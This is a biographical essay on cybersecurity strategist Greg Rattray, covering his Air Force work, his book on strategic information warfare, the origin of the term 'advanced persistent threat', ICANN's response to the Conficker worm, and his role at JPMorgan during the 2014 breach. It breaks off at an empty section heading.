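# Greg Rattray: a career in cyber strategy and security leadership

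## Air Force career and the book on strategic information warfare, to 2001

Gregory J. Rattray (born 1962) is a retired US Air Force colonel and a specialist in cybersecurity strategy. He graduated from the Air Force Academy in 1984. Before retiring from the service in 2007, he commanded an information warfare squadron (around 2001), was director for cybersecurity on the White House's National Security Council, and led the operations group of the Air Force Information Warfare Center. By his own account, he coined the term "advanced persistent threat" for a capable intruder who keeps pursuing chosen targets. From 2007 to 2010 he was chief internet security adviser to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. He was founding partner and chief executive of the consultancy Delta Risk. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at the bank JPMorgan Chase, first as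 global chief information security officer, responsible for protecting its data and systems, and then as head of global cyber partnerships. He also co-founded the consultancy Next Peak, helped to organise private cyber assistance to Ukraine, and became chief strategy officer of the security company Andesite.

Most of that outline comes from Andesite's company biography, *Greg Rattray*, and from Aspen Digital, which gives the JPMorgan dates. The Atlantic Council's *Gregory Rattray* is worded too much like Andesite's biography to count as independent confirmation.

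### From the Academy to San Antonio

Rattray trained in history and policy. At the Academy he took political science and military history, according to the Cyber Conflict Studies Association's *Greg Rattray*. He also holds a master's degree in public policy from Harvard's Kennedy School and a doctorate in international affairs from the Fletcher School at Tufts University. In the early 1990s he went back to the Academy as an assistant professor. One of his cadets there later wrote about network security and left the fullest account of these years, Bejtlich's *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat* (2020). The doctoral thesis, Bejtlich writes, became the 2001 book. (Bejtlich gives Rattray 21 years in the Air Force. Aspen Digital's figure of 23 fits the dates of 1984 and 2007 better.)

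At Air Force headquarters, Rattray was deputy chief of the Defensive Information Warfare Division. He then commanded the 23rd Information Operations Squadron, which worked on the Air Force's information warfare tactics and choice of targets. From August 2000 until 2011, the squadron was in San Antonio, Texas, at Kelly, a former air base that became an annex of Lackland Air Force Base. The U.S. Air Force's *39th information operations squadron* lists it under a wing at Lackland, and Bejtlich, who was working in the Air Force's computer emergency response team at the time, places it on Security Hill in San Antonio. *Information warfare*, Bruce Berkowitz's winter 2002 review of the book, mistakenly places it at Fort Meade, Maryland. The author's note to Rattray (2001), which MIT Press published in April of that year, already calls him the squadron's commander, so he probably took command between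 August 2000 and April 2001.

Rattray backed a project at Nellis Air Force Base, outside Las Vegas, to write information warfare doctrine, the official account of how a service intends to fight. Bejtlich, by then close to leaving the Air Force, thought the project was a poor use of time. Rattray persuaded him that someone had to write down how the emergency response team actually defended its networks. Bejtlich later told Rattray that the project had been a good idea.

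### What counts as strategic information warfare

Strategic information warfare means attacking and defending, for political ends, the information systems a society depends on. It is "strategic" in the same sense as strategic bombing, which bypasses the enemy's army to hit the country behind it in the hope that the government will give in. Rattray did not invent the phrase; Molander, Wilson and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had already used it in *Strategic Information Warfare Rising* (1998), part of a defence policy project that treated electric power, telecommunications and transport as the likely targets.

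Rattray (2001), in *Strategic Warfare in Cyberspace*, draws the boundary more tightly. An attacker can put an information system out of action with a bomb, by jamming its signals or burning out its circuits, or by feeding it false data that deceive its users or make it crash. Berkowitz calls these mechanical, electromagnetic and digital attack. Rattray mentions them all, but a sentence from early in the book, which Hoffman, in *Strategic Warfare in Cyberspace*, a review of the same title, picks out, settles the scope: "[T]his book focuses on digital attacks." Jamming a radar is therefore electronic warfare and falls outside. So does blowing up a telephone exchange, even though the phones go just as dead. (When the attacks of September 2001 destroyed a single Verizon switching facility in lower Manhattan, Berkowitz notes, some faults lasted for months.)

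Rattray defines strategic information warfare by its purpose as well as its means, which excludes financial crime and economic espionage. A thief may break into a bank's computers for money, and a spy may break into a company's to copy its designs, but a strategic attacker wants another government to change course. The distinction is hard to maintain because all of them may start with the same break-in, and Rattray himself later applied it less strictly. By 2014 he was writing that theft of intellectual property could do enough economic harm to count as a threat to national security.

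Rattray's definition also does not quite cover conventional forces attacking with the help of computers, as Calvert (2002) points out in *Strategic Warfare in Cyberspace*, a review for librarians. Most people in the 1990s had this kind of warfare in mind. Journalists called the 1991 Gulf War the first information war because American forces used computers and communications so well.

There was a good case for Rattray's narrow subject, because it did not depend on a general theory of information. Martin Libicki, of the US Naval Academy, recalls that many people in the field wanted a single theory to cover everything with the word "information" in it. The idea lost support once they realised that no such theory existed, and the electronic warfare specialists went back to supporting air operations.

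### When a strategic campaign could work

After defining his terms in the book, Rattray examines the conditions under which any kind of strategic warfare succeeds, drawing on a long case study of American airpower from 1919 to 1945. He returned to the subject in "Comparing Airpower and Cyberpower", a paper for Goldman and Arquilla's *Cyber Analogies* (2014), a collection for US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks. The paper builds on the book and details the lessons he drew from the history of bombers.

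An attacker first has to get past the defences. Rattray thinks attack is easy and defence hard in computer networks, but he warns against treating that as permanent. Early airpower theorists were certain that bombers would get through. The Italian general Giulio Douhet wrote that "Aerial warfare admits no defense, only offense," and for part of the 1930s he looked right, because bombers could fly higher and faster than fighters. Radar, better radios and heavily armed interceptors then reduced the bombers' advantage. American air planners went on believing in the unescorted daylight bomber until 1943, and crews of the Eighth Air Force died over Germany as a result. Rattray calls this doctrinal "lock-in": a service builds itself around a theory and stops noticing evidence against it. Better methods of attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, could reduce hackers' advantage as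 radar reduced that of bombers.

Attribution also affects retaliation, because a country that cannot tell who attacked it cannot credibly threaten to hit back. Striking first does not help either, because the attacker's capability, unlike Douhet's bombers, is not parked on an airfield where it can be bombed.

Finding the right targets is much harder. Germany did not mobilise fully until 1942, and its economy had more slack than American planners assumed when they expected a few well-placed blows to bring it down. German engineers redesigned machines to use fewer ball bearings, and aircraft makers dispersed their factories. Meanwhile the bombers kept changing targets, from submarines to aircraft and ball-bearing plants, then to support for the Normandy landings and finally to oil and transport, and each change gave the Germans time to repair. The official American survey after the war concluded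 that the worst damage came from hitting the basic industries on which others relied. In his paper, Rattray expects the same trouble in cyberspace, and probably more of it, because engineers can reroute or rebuild a network far faster than they can rebuild a factory.

The bomber commanders also didn't know how well their attacks were working. They counted aircraft sent and tons dropped, which measured only their own effort, and they read too much into photographs of wrecked roofs. Anyone who attacks a power grid or payment system through its software will find it at least as hard to tell lasting damage from a brief disruption.

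Rattray judges that past strategic campaigns often failed because their planners had not worked out how the damage they inflicted would produce the political result they wanted. In one of his examples, a few teenagers calling themselves Milw0rm broke into India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in 1998 to protest against the country's nuclear tests, but India kept its nuclear weapons. Calvert concludes from the book that if teenage hackers can get into "secure" systems, a determined enemy can too. That is true, but getting in is easier than achieving a political result.

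### Building the capacity, and the American record of the 1990s

Even where the conditions look good, someone must be able to run the campaign or defend against it. Rattray calls this ability organisational technological capacity. In Berkowitz's summary of the argument, a military service adopts a new form of warfare in steps. A technology appears, someone proposes a way to fight with it, and at least one service turns the proposal into doctrine. Commanders derive weapons requirements from the doctrine, the weapons arrive, and the service then corrects its tactics through experience. A service can stall at any step, depending on whether it rewards new ideas, whether it has inventive managers and enough technical experts, and whether regulation discourages investment.

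A shortage of trained people was the main limit on the bomber force. The Army's air arm could send trainee pilots to civilian flying schools, but no civilian trade produced bombardiers, so it had to draw on the RAF's schools and experience. Aircraft repair instructors kept leaving for better-paid jobs in depots and factories. According to Rattray's later paper, the need for trained people is the most transferable lesson, and the supply of them limits what the United States can do in cyberspace more than doctrine does.

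The book then turns to what the United States did between 1991 and 1999, starting from electronic warfare. According to the U.S. Air Force's *688th Information Operations Wing*, the service concluded from the success against Iraqi command systems in the Gulf War that the same methods could extend to information of every kind, and it renamed its electronic warfare centre in San Antonio accordingly. Berkowitz writes that Rattray follows the shift from jamming towards manipulating an opponent's information systems, while the government "inched forward" on doctrine, policies and programmes. In March 1999, Government Executive's *Information warfare strategy takes shape* described an unsigned White House directive that would bring information into every part of national security strategy. It would accompany a May 1998 directive that asked the FBI to create a national cyberspace defence.

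Most of this part concerns defence, partly because the details of offensive planning were classified and partly because Rattray saw the problem in defence. The government could once take over the running of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, in wartime. By the 1990s the AT&T monopoly was gone, and officials had to deal with many operators, some of them young internet firms with little experience of working with government. Competition also pushed companies to build for normal demand, without spare capacity. The control systems that run pipelines and transport were also exposed to attack. Some attacks, such as flooding a server with traffic until it fails, are hard to stop unless everyone who runs a server takes precautions.

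Rattray did find one encouraging precedent. Fear that computers would misread the year 2000 had led agencies, regulators and companies to work together, and they had made good progress. He wanted more such cooperation between business and government, and would argue for it for the rest of his career. He also warned that preparation would get harder the longer the country waited.

### Reception, and Berkowitz's objections

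The reviews were good. Bruen (2002), in *Strategic Warfare in Cyberspace*, highly recommended the book to computer security professionals, who in his view seldom thought about war between states. Hoffman, a lawyer specialising in the law of war, called it essential reading for people without a technical background and praised its scepticism. Bejtlich gave it four stars in 2002 and later thought that rating too low, though as a former student he is hardly neutral. The Cyber Conflict Studies Association calls the book "seminal", but Rattray founded it. Berkowitz's praise is more credible because he also had complaints. He thought this was probably the first original book on the subject by someone who had worked in information warfare operations, and he liked the history of the 1990s best.

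Berkowitz's main complaint is about hype. He says early enthusiasts for bombing were far ahead of reality, and Rattray might have pointed out that enthusiasts for information warfare could be making the same mistake. This was a sound warning to the field, but not a new one. *Military Theory and Information Warfare* (Henry and Peartree, 1998) had opened with Douhet to show how theorists turn a passing phase of technology into an eternal truth. The complaint seems a little unfair to Rattray, since Calvert's review describes the book as an account of how people failed to see the limits of strategic bombing. Berkowitz himself reports Rattray's hint that information warfare might need as long as bombing did to become effective, which Berkowitz puts at nearly 50 years. Even that may be too short, because his review dates bombing's real success, precise strikes with almost no unintended damage,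 to the Balkan campaigns of the mid-1990s, some 75 years after Rattray's case study begins.

Rattray's own comparison raises a more awkward problem for him. In their introduction, Goldman and Arquilla observe that strategic bombing has mostly failed to achieve what its planners wanted, while aircraft supporting armies and fleets transformed the battlefield. If cyberspace follows the same pattern, attacks on a whole society, the subject of Rattray's book, will matter less than hacking in support of ordinary military operations. Berkowitz expected this for the foreseeable future. Rattray's 2014 paper allows for the supporting role, using the American air operation at Saint-Mihiel in 1918 as its model, but the book's title and framework are about strategic attack.

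Berkowitz also finds the book centred on the Air Force. He says it hardly mentions the Navy's extensive work in the 1980s and omits early studies by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Those studies grew out of the discovery that Soviet planners were worried about an American electronic combat effort that barely existed. He attributes the omissions to Rattray's background, not bias. Rattray could reply that much of this was electronic warfare and that his American story starts in 1991. That would justify the book's definition of its subject more than its history, because ideas from those years influenced what came later.

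The comparison with bombers is an airman's choice, and a different comparison gives different lessons. In the same 2014 collection, Nicholas Lambert examines Britain's 1914 plan for economic warfare, which the government abandoned within weeks because the damage to world trade and finance was also hurting Britain and neutral countries. Someone attacking a bank's computers may likewise have to worry about destroying their own country's savings, which is not a concern for a crew bombing a factory.

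The book leaves out Kosovo, although NATO's air campaign against Serbian forces took place in the spring of 1999, within the period it covers. Berkowitz thinks Rattray had time to include it, and Rattray probably did, since the book discusses virus attacks from early 2000. The book's definition partly explains the omission, because it covers digital attacks and much of the American information effort was persuasion, such as beaming interviews with US policy-makers into Kosovo homes by satellite television. An unnamed official told Government Executive in March 1999 that this effort was apparently having "a lot of impact", but official reports later called the wartime attempts to shape Serbian perceptions "amateurish". The United States also went to war without having settled the legal and policy questions about attacking enemy computers, which are Rattray's subject. This would have been his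 best evidence that the country lacked the organisation for this kind of war. Berkowitz reports that the Pentagon brought offensive and defensive planning together under US Space Command partly because of the failure.

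## The White House, the term "advanced persistent threat", ICANN and Delta Risk, 2002 to 2014

### At the White House

Rattray first worked at the White House as a fellow on loan from the Air Force. According to *Biosketches of Authors*, in the National Academies' proceedings of a 2010 workshop on deterring cyberattacks, he served the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board. From 2003 to 2005 he was director for cybersecurity on the National Security Council staff. Several later biographies credit him, as director, with a key part in the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, the Bush administration's plan for protecting computer networks. But the Board released the final version in February 2003, so he must have done most of that work as a fellow.

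President Bush set up the Board by executive order in October 2001, under a special adviser for cybersecurity, and abolished both the Board and the adviser's post in February 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Rattray therefore took over the policy just as the office that had written it closed. The strategy relied on persuasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* (2003) describes it as a successor to a 2000 Clinton plan, with recommendations that companies, states and others might wish to follow to secure their own parts of the network.

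The only sources on Rattray's own role are biographies, which people usually write themselves. The National Academies biography says he led national policy on cybersecurity. It lists an executive order on information sharing, presidential directives on critical infrastructure and incident response, and the division of cyber duties at the new Department of Homeland Security. "Led" may overstate his role, because he was one of two White House directors with this responsibility. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Meeting Minutes and Briefing Materials for July 22, 2003 Meeting* (2003) lists Cheryl Peace as director for cyberspace security at the Homeland Security Council, a separate White House body.

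Later biographies give Rattray more credit for the first national cyber exercises than earlier ones do. These exercises take officials and company staff through an invented attack to find out who would call whom and what they could do. A profile at Coursalytics, a directory of courses, seems to date from his time as a partner at Delta Risk and says he "helped initiate" the first national programme to involve both government and private companies. By 2014 the biography at Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference, said he "initiated" it, and a later Atlantic Council page credits him with pioneering the Defense Department's exercises as well. The oldest and most modest wording, "helped initiate", is probably the safest.

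According to the biographies, he was also a senior security adviser to the government on foreign investment, covering takeovers and outsourcing in telecommunications and information technology. Governments review such deals because whoever owns or maintains a telephone network may be able to listen in on it or switch it off. The biographies do not name any deal he advised on, so his influence is hard to judge.

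### An unclassified name for Chinese intruders

Between leaving the White House and retiring as a colonel in 2007, Rattray commanded the Operations Group of the Air Force Information Warfare Center in San Antonio. Part of his job was to work with the defense industrial base, the companies that design and make equipment for the US military. These companies keep weapons designs on their own networks, and by then intruders were after those designs. Bejtlich estimated in *Is APT After You?* (2010), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, that the intruders had mainly targeted military networks in the late 1990s, then added civilian agencies from 2000 and contractors with security clearances from 2005.

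The military had concluded that the Chinese government was behind the campaigns and gave them a classified code name, Titan Rain. The classification made it hard to warn the contractors, since many of the people who ran their networks had no clearance. In an interview quoted in CyberWire's *APT*, Rattray recalls a decision to bring in the information and security chiefs of the Air Force's main contractors for an unclassified briefing. He prepared the presentation and coined "advanced persistent threat" for it, "really just to create a construct for a conversation" about how these intrusions differed from one-off hacking. The Defense Department then extended the effort to its contractors generally. People kept using the phrase in those talks, and reporters picked it up.

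*Time* had printed the name Titan Rain in 2005, and about a year later an Air Force general, William Lord, said that China had downloaded 10 to 20 terabytes of data from the Pentagon's unclassified network. Anyone who read the news could guess whom the Air Force had in mind. But classification rules still forbade an officer briefing a contractor from using the classified name with people who had no clearance. *APT and why I don't like the term* (Duncan, 2016) quotes Bejtlich giving this explanation in a 2010 magazine article.

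Bejtlich explained each word of the phrase in January 2010, in TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?*:

- **Advanced** means that the intruders can work across the whole range of techniques. They may use a well-known flaw and a free tool if those are enough, or find a new flaw if the target is well defended.
- **Persistent** means that they have orders to carry out a mission. They need not be active all the time, as long as they keep whatever access the mission requires.
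- **Threat** means people, with organisation, money and a motive. A piece of malicious software is only their tool.

People most often misunderstand the word "advanced". Bejtlich later said in The Daily Swig's *Former military intelligence officer introduces idea of 'network resident threats'* that the full range of methods runs from free downloads to tampered hardware and attacks on satellites, and that only a few countries can cover it. But a typical intrusion may look quite ordinary. The security firm Mandiant, quoted in TaoSecurity's *You Down with APT?* (2009), thought the attackers were "not very different from any other intruder" except in perseverance and resources. Moran (2011) likewise places the sophistication more in how the attackers organise themselves than in their technology.

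The phrase mostly refers to espionage, which Rattray's 2001 book had left out of its definition of strategic information warfare. If defenders at the time were right, the danger he named was also far more common than the one his book was about. *Security Intelligence*, a 2009 essay for the security training organisation SANS, argues that nearly all the real trouble was theft of information, yet press articles on "cyber attack" outnumbered those on "cyber espionage" by more than six to one.

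### 2006 or 2007?

Rattray publicly claimed credit for the phrase in a tweet on 9 October 2020, which gave the year as 2007. Bejtlich welcomed the tweet in a TaoSecurity post the next day. For years he had credited an unnamed Air Force colonel and given the year as 2006, based on what he had heard from colleagues at defence companies who had worked with the colonel's team. He later learned from another source that the colonel was Rattray. In 2020 Rattray confirmed this to him and corrected the year to 2007, which Bejtlich accepted.

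Rattray may have accepted the 2007 date too quickly. The SANS essay's writer, apparently the analyst Mike Cloppert, remembers first hearing the term from the Eighth Air Force "in a small meeting in 2006". He was recalling this after three years, while Rattray, who coined the term, was looking back after thirteen. Rattray also seems to associate the whole subject with 2007. In *'Internet underground' fight demands better cybersecurity intelligence* (2013), he dates the return of advanced, persistent threats to about that year, although the military had been tracking Titan Rain since the early 2000s.

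The other accounts add little evidence about the date. Duncan takes 2006 from Bejtlich. CyberWire's presenter also says 2006, while introducing an interview in which Rattray gives no year. *Danger Everywhere*, from MxD, an American centre for cybersecurity in manufacturing, gives 2007 and relies on the same interview. IT Business Edge's *The Most Famous Advanced Persistent Threats in History* dates the earliest use to 2005, but for a way of tricking selected employees, whereas Rattray used the phrase for particular people. He may have tried it out in small meetings in 2006 and taken it to a larger group of contractors in 2007. The better date for the first use seems to be 2006.

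There is less doubt about who coined the term. Cloppert's credit to the Eighth Air Force is compatible with Rattray's account, and Bejtlich heard of Rattray's role from other people before Rattray confirmed it. But Bejtlich also mentions "his team", and a staff might well produce a phrase for a briefing together.

### A proper noun or a sales pitch

At first hardly anyone outside the defence industry knew the phrase. In July 2009 Bejtlich mentioned it to a respected security industry analyst, who had never heard it. A Google search that left out three companies already using the term found 34 results. A similar search found 169 in January 2010, during the week when people were arguing over the break-in at Google that became known as Operation Aurora.

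As the phrase spread, its meaning widened. According to CyberWire, it first meant Chinese espionage, then espionage by any state, including the United States, and finally any intruder, including criminals and activists, who stays in a network unnoticed for a long time. As early as 2009, the SANS essay, whose author had heard the term from the Air Force, applied it to any sophisticated adversary with long-term strategic goals.

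Many security professionals thought "advanced persistent threat" (APT) was a marketing term. In the comments on Bejtlich's January 2010 post, someone from the research firm Forrester promised to advise customers to ignore it, and worried that they would soon ask whether their antivirus software had "anti-APT features". Another commenter, from the security company Tenable, complained that the industry needed a new term because "espionage" wasn't sexy enough. A third objected that criminals also have the orders, money and organisation in Bejtlich's definitions, and asked why people didn't just say that governments do it.

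Another reader asked why gangs that steal money did not count as APT. Someone from Mandiant answered that thieves tend to leave once they have the cash, while APT intruders keep compromised machines for later. The comments carry no names, but the next reply is plainly Bejtlich's. He agreed with Mandiant and added that APT is a "proper noun" that refers to actual people, who are different from the people who steal money.

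This is a good defence of the phrase as the Air Force first used it. A criminal gang with the same habits is no more "the APT" than a stranger with the same job is your neighbour. It does nothing for the phrase as a general category, which is how people were coming to use it, and Bejtlich had encouraged them by defining each word in general terms. The line between spies and thieves has also blurred. Bejtlich himself told The Daily Swig that North Korea had turned to hacking for currency, and in 2013 Rattray described an "Internet underground" that began as criminal and was later "turned over" to state-sponsored attacks. (At JPMorgan he would read the 2014 breach as a state attack.)

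Bejtlich largely agreed with the critics about the marketing. According to Duncan, he wrote in 2010 that vendors saw the attention after the Google break-in as a way to revive slumping sales. Duncan's own example is "Santa-APT", the name a security company gave, on very little evidence, to whoever was behind a malicious Christmas app in 2015. Moran notes the complaint that victims also use the label for any attack they failed to stop, however crude.

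The term does mark a real distinction between attackers who will take any victim and those who want a particular one. The security writer Bruce Schneier took a few years to accept the term, and in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* he still calls it a buzzword. He points out that an ordinary criminal wants a thousand credit card numbers and does not care whose, so it is enough to be better protected than most other people. An attacker who wants you in particular will not move on to someone easier, so only the absolute level of your security matters. Rattray made the same point in a 2020 tweet, saying that such attackers go after what they want "no matter the strength of defenses". The SANS essay concludes that some break-ins are inevitable, and that defenders should work on slowing intruders down and noticing them sooner. This argument applies whether the intruder works for Beijing or for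 a gang, so it doesn't depend on the term naming a particular attacker.

### ICANN and the Conficker worm

After retiring from the Air Force, Rattray became chief internet security adviser to ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. When someone types a web address, this system looks up the number of the computer that holds the site. A separate organisation, called a registry, keeps the list of names under each ending, such as .com or .org. ICANN has contracts with the registries for general endings, but it can do little more than make requests of the registries for country endings such as .cn.

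The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself across a network, was the big test of his time there. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Each infected machine joined a botnet, a collection of computers that one controller can command remotely.

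Older botnets reached their controllers through a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders learned to block. Conficker instead used a formula to generate 250 random-looking names from each day's date. Every infected computer generated the same list and tried to contact the names on it. The worm's author could generate the list too and had to register only one of the names and put a server there, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

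Anyone who took the worm apart could run the formula for future dates, and by mid-January 2009 researchers were doing so. A small company, Support Intelligence, began registering about 500 of the names a day, largely at its own expense, and pointed them at "sinkholes", servers that record which infected machines connect to them. The worm accepted only code signed with its author's secret key, so the researchers could use the sinkholes to watch infected machines but not to send them code to remove the worm.

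*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives an account from inside ICANN's security team. The registry operator Neustar decided that the work depended on one overburdened person, and contacted ICANN's chief internet security adviser, whom Piscitello doesn't name but who was Rattray. On 3 February ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft, researchers and registries met in Atlanta. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names themselves. ICANN's management agreed to consider waiving the contract terms that prevented this, and its security staff agreed to contact the country registries. Eleven days later Rattray (2009), in *Conflicker, DNS Security and what ICANN is doing about it*, called this kind of joint response "a model for dealing with distributed, evolving threats".

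Within the week, on 20 February, Microsoft received reports of a new version of the worm. From 1 April, it would draw on a pool of 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than 100 domain endings. Infected machines could now also pass updates directly to one another. ICANN's staff sent each country registry its own list of names to block, and found that some of the registries' contact details were out of date. Some registry operators refused to act without a court order, and because the list changed daily, even one day's delay could leave names unblocked.

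Rattray meanwhile tried to calm the press. In ICANN's *Conficker Worm Warrants Vigilance, Not Panic* (2009), he predicted that 1 April would "come and go without most people noticing anything different". He seems to have been right. Nearly all of the fifteen people The Rendon Group interviewed for its 2010 study thought the working group had kept Conficker's author from taking control of the botnet, but all fifteen were members judging their own work. The author had still moved nearly a million machines to the new version, which no longer depended on domain names. The author's intentions were still unclear at the time of the study, which made it hard to tell how much harm the blocking had prevented.

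Blocking domain names also did not remove the worm from infected computers. In October 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, put the number of infected systems at about seven million. The worm switched off Windows updates and security software, and millions of counterfeit copies of Windows could not get the patch. The working group considered its failure to remove the worm its biggest, though some members doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic.

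Piscitello's main lesson is that blocking does not scale. With a small change to the program, Conficker's author could add another hundred domain endings, and the defenders would then have to persuade another hundred organisations. The effort also relied on volunteers and personal trust, and nobody kept a proper record of it. ICANN afterwards set up a fast procedure for waiving contract terms in an emergency, and proposed a permanent response centre for the domain name system. When ICANN later appointed a chief security officer, the Internet Governance Project, a critic of ICANN, objected that ICANN cannot solve most of the security threats internet users face. Conficker supports that view, since ICANN could not clean a single computer or give orders to a country registry. It helped mostly by knowing whom to call, which was valuable in an emergency, and members of the working group said this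 had saved them time when they had little.

### Delta Risk

When Rattray discussed ICANN's work on the radio in May 2010, Federal News Network's *ICANN gets advice from security veteran* (2010) introduced him as both ICANN's security adviser and a principal at the consultancy Delta Risk. He soon took a third job. *International Engagement on Cyber Conference (Panel 2)* (Harmala, 2011) lists him in March 2011 as senior vice president of security at BITS, part of the Financial Services Roundtable, an association of financial companies. The Cyber Conflict Studies Association's biography describes his work there on good practice and pilot programmes for the sector. It also extends his time at ICANN to 2011, while most other biographies end it in 2010.

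Delta Risk sold military experience of cyber operations. In its tenth-anniversary release, Delta Risk (2017) traces the business to training and cyber exercises for the Air Force and the Defense Department. It later moved into security assessments and incident response. The company's work overlapped with Rattray's other interests. In 2010 Jason Healey was teaching its course on cyber conflict while serving as executive director of the Cyber Conflict Studies Association, which Rattray had founded.

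Rattray's biographies call him the company's founding partner and chief executive, but a business directory names Robert B. Schmidt and Christopher Fogle as its founders. Delta Risk (2015) calls Schmidt "co-founder", which implies at least one other, and the company's anniversary release says "a small cadre of former U.S. military operations experts" founded it in October 2007. That description and date fit Rattray, who had left the Air Force that year. He was a partner by 2010 and chief executive by March 2013, so he was certainly an early leader of the firm and quite possibly one of several founders.

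He left for JPMorgan in 2014. In April 2015 the Chertoff Group, former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff's consultancy, bought a majority of Delta Risk through a holding company. Holley's *San Antonio Cybersecurity Firm With Federal Government Ties Gets $3M* reports that the co-founders received 19% of the holding company, but does not name them.

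## JPMorgan Chase, the 2014 breach and cooperation between banks and government

Rattray became JPMorgan's chief information security officer (CISO) in June 2014, just as hackers were breaking into the bank. Nobody had held the post full-time for months. His predecessor, Anthony Belfiore, had followed several other JPMorgan executives to the payment processor First Data, and Anish Bhimani was filling in while doing at least one other job, according to *JPMorgan suffered exodus of tech talent before breach by hackers*, a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. Rattray reported to Jim Cummings, another former Air Force colonel, who had joined the bank early that year and helped hire him.

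### A stolen password and an overlooked server

In April the hackers obtained the security certificate of the company that ran a website for JPMorgan's charity races, according to iTnews' *JPMorgan found breach through Corporate Challenge site*. They also stole a bank employee's login details that spring, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Entry Point of JPMorgan Data Breach Is Identified*.

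Most big banks use two-factor authentication, which requires staff to enter a one-time code as well as a password, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. JPMorgan used it too, but its security team had apparently neglected to add it to one server, according to unnamed people who spoke to the *New York Times*. Reuters summarised the *Times* story in *JPMorgan data breach entry point identified* (2014), published by The Star. Bloomberg's sources had earlier blamed a flaw in the bank's website, but by 2015 Bloomberg also pointed to the server.

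JPMorgan took about two months to notice the breach. Some of its specialists saw unusual activity in late July, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Luck helped in discovery of breach at JPMorgan* (2014). Hold Security, a small Milwaukee firm, had found a billion stolen usernames and passwords, including some from the race website. The intruders had used some of the same foreign servers against that site and the bank, which helped to expose the larger breach. The bank dated its discovery to about a week before 7 August, according to Information Security News' *Cyberattack at JPMorgan Chase Also Hit Website*, but Bloomberg's sources said mid-August. JPMorgan probably suspected a break-in by the end of July and needed part of August to find out how far it had gone.

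The hackers got the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of about 76 million households and 7 million small businesses, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2014), filed with regulators on 2 October. The bank had found no evidence that they took account numbers, passwords or Social Security numbers, and had seen no unusual fraud.

### Suspecting the Kremlin

Most of what is known about Rattray's handling of the breach comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters relied heavily on unnamed sources. The fullest account is Bloomberg Businessweek's *JPMorgan Goes to War* (2015). Several people connected to the investigation told the magazine that Rattray and Cummings strongly suspected the Russian government very early. A senior US official said the message reached the White House through back channels.

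It was reasonable to suspect Russia in August 2014. The United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and JPMorgan was helping to carry them out. The Moscow Times (2014), citing Bloomberg, reported that the FBI was considering whether the Russian government was involved. Information from the FBI was one reason some of the bank's security staff suspected Russia, according to a Bloomberg story that the blog emptywheel quotes.

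The attackers also seemed to have deleted or altered server logs, which investigators use to retrace an intruder's steps. They had spent time on servers that held nothing of obvious value to a criminal, and had not taken card numbers or passwords, which are easy to sell. Rattray and Cummings thought the intruders might be studying the bank's weaknesses for later use. That would have matched the kind of attacker Rattray had coined the term "advanced persistent threat" to describe.

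Other clues pointed to criminals. By early September the bank's investigators had found signs that the stolen data had travelled to a Russian city through a network of computers for hire, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Dissent's (2014) *Computers for Hire Said to Send JPMorgan Data to Russia*. The FBI gave weight to the hackers' use of a St Petersburg data centre of a kind popular with low-level spammers. Neither clue settled the matter, because a government could rent the same machines.

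The FBI started with two teams, one for attacks by governments and one for crime, because it did not know which it would need. According to two people familiar with the investigation, Rattray and Cummings had already decided which kind of attack it was and advised the bank's security staff to call the breach a probable national security event. They then made their case to more than a dozen federal agents in an hour-long conference call, less than three weeks after the discovery of the breach, which the magazine dates to 27 August.

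The bank stood to gain from this argument because it wanted a letter from the Justice Department excusing it from notifying customers and regulators, or at least letting it delay. The department rarely grants such waivers, and usually only when a company can show that a state-sponsored or serious criminal attack requires complete secrecy. One person said bank executives were pressing Rattray and Cummings to get the letter. They may have sincerely believed Russia was responsible, but a finding against Russia would also have spared the bank some embarrassment, at least for a while.

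Within two weeks of the call, the FBI gave the case to its criminal specialists and told the bank it would not get the letter. In October, FBI and Secret Service officials publicly blamed cybercriminals, The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Investigators Rule Out Russian Cyberattack on Chase Bank* (2014). JPMorgan told Bloomberg that it had been open to all theories early on but "never concluded that this was a state-sponsored attack". This is consistent with the claim that the bank's two security chiefs suspected one.

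### The dispute over evidence

While asking the government for help, Rattray and Cummings tightly limited access to data about the attack. Two people familiar with the decision said the pair wanted to prevent leaks and keep control of the investigation. Others said Rattray put off requests from law enforcement with vague explanations about legal process. The Secret Service became so frustrated that it threatened to seize the evidence, according to one person. Joseph Demarest, head of the FBI's cyber division, then called the bank's chief operating officer, Matthew Zames, and the two sides signed a formal agreement on sharing information.

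JPMorgan's spokeswoman, Patricia Wexler, said the report of clashes was "not true". Demarest called the FBI's relationship with the bank "outstanding". The government announced charges in November 2015. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General and Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announce Charges*, Attorney General Loretta Lynch thanked the victims for their "full cooperation", and the Manhattan prosecutor Preet Bharara cited the case as an example of working closely and early with law enforcement.

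The official praise is weak evidence against a dispute. Lynch and Bharara were talking about a dozen companies at once, and prosecutors seldom criticise victims on the day they announce charges. Demarest is a better witness because he would have known about a dispute, but he spoke after the agreement, when relations may well have recovered. There probably was a dispute over access, but the threat to seize evidence is less certain because it comes from one unnamed person.

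### What the prosecutions revealed

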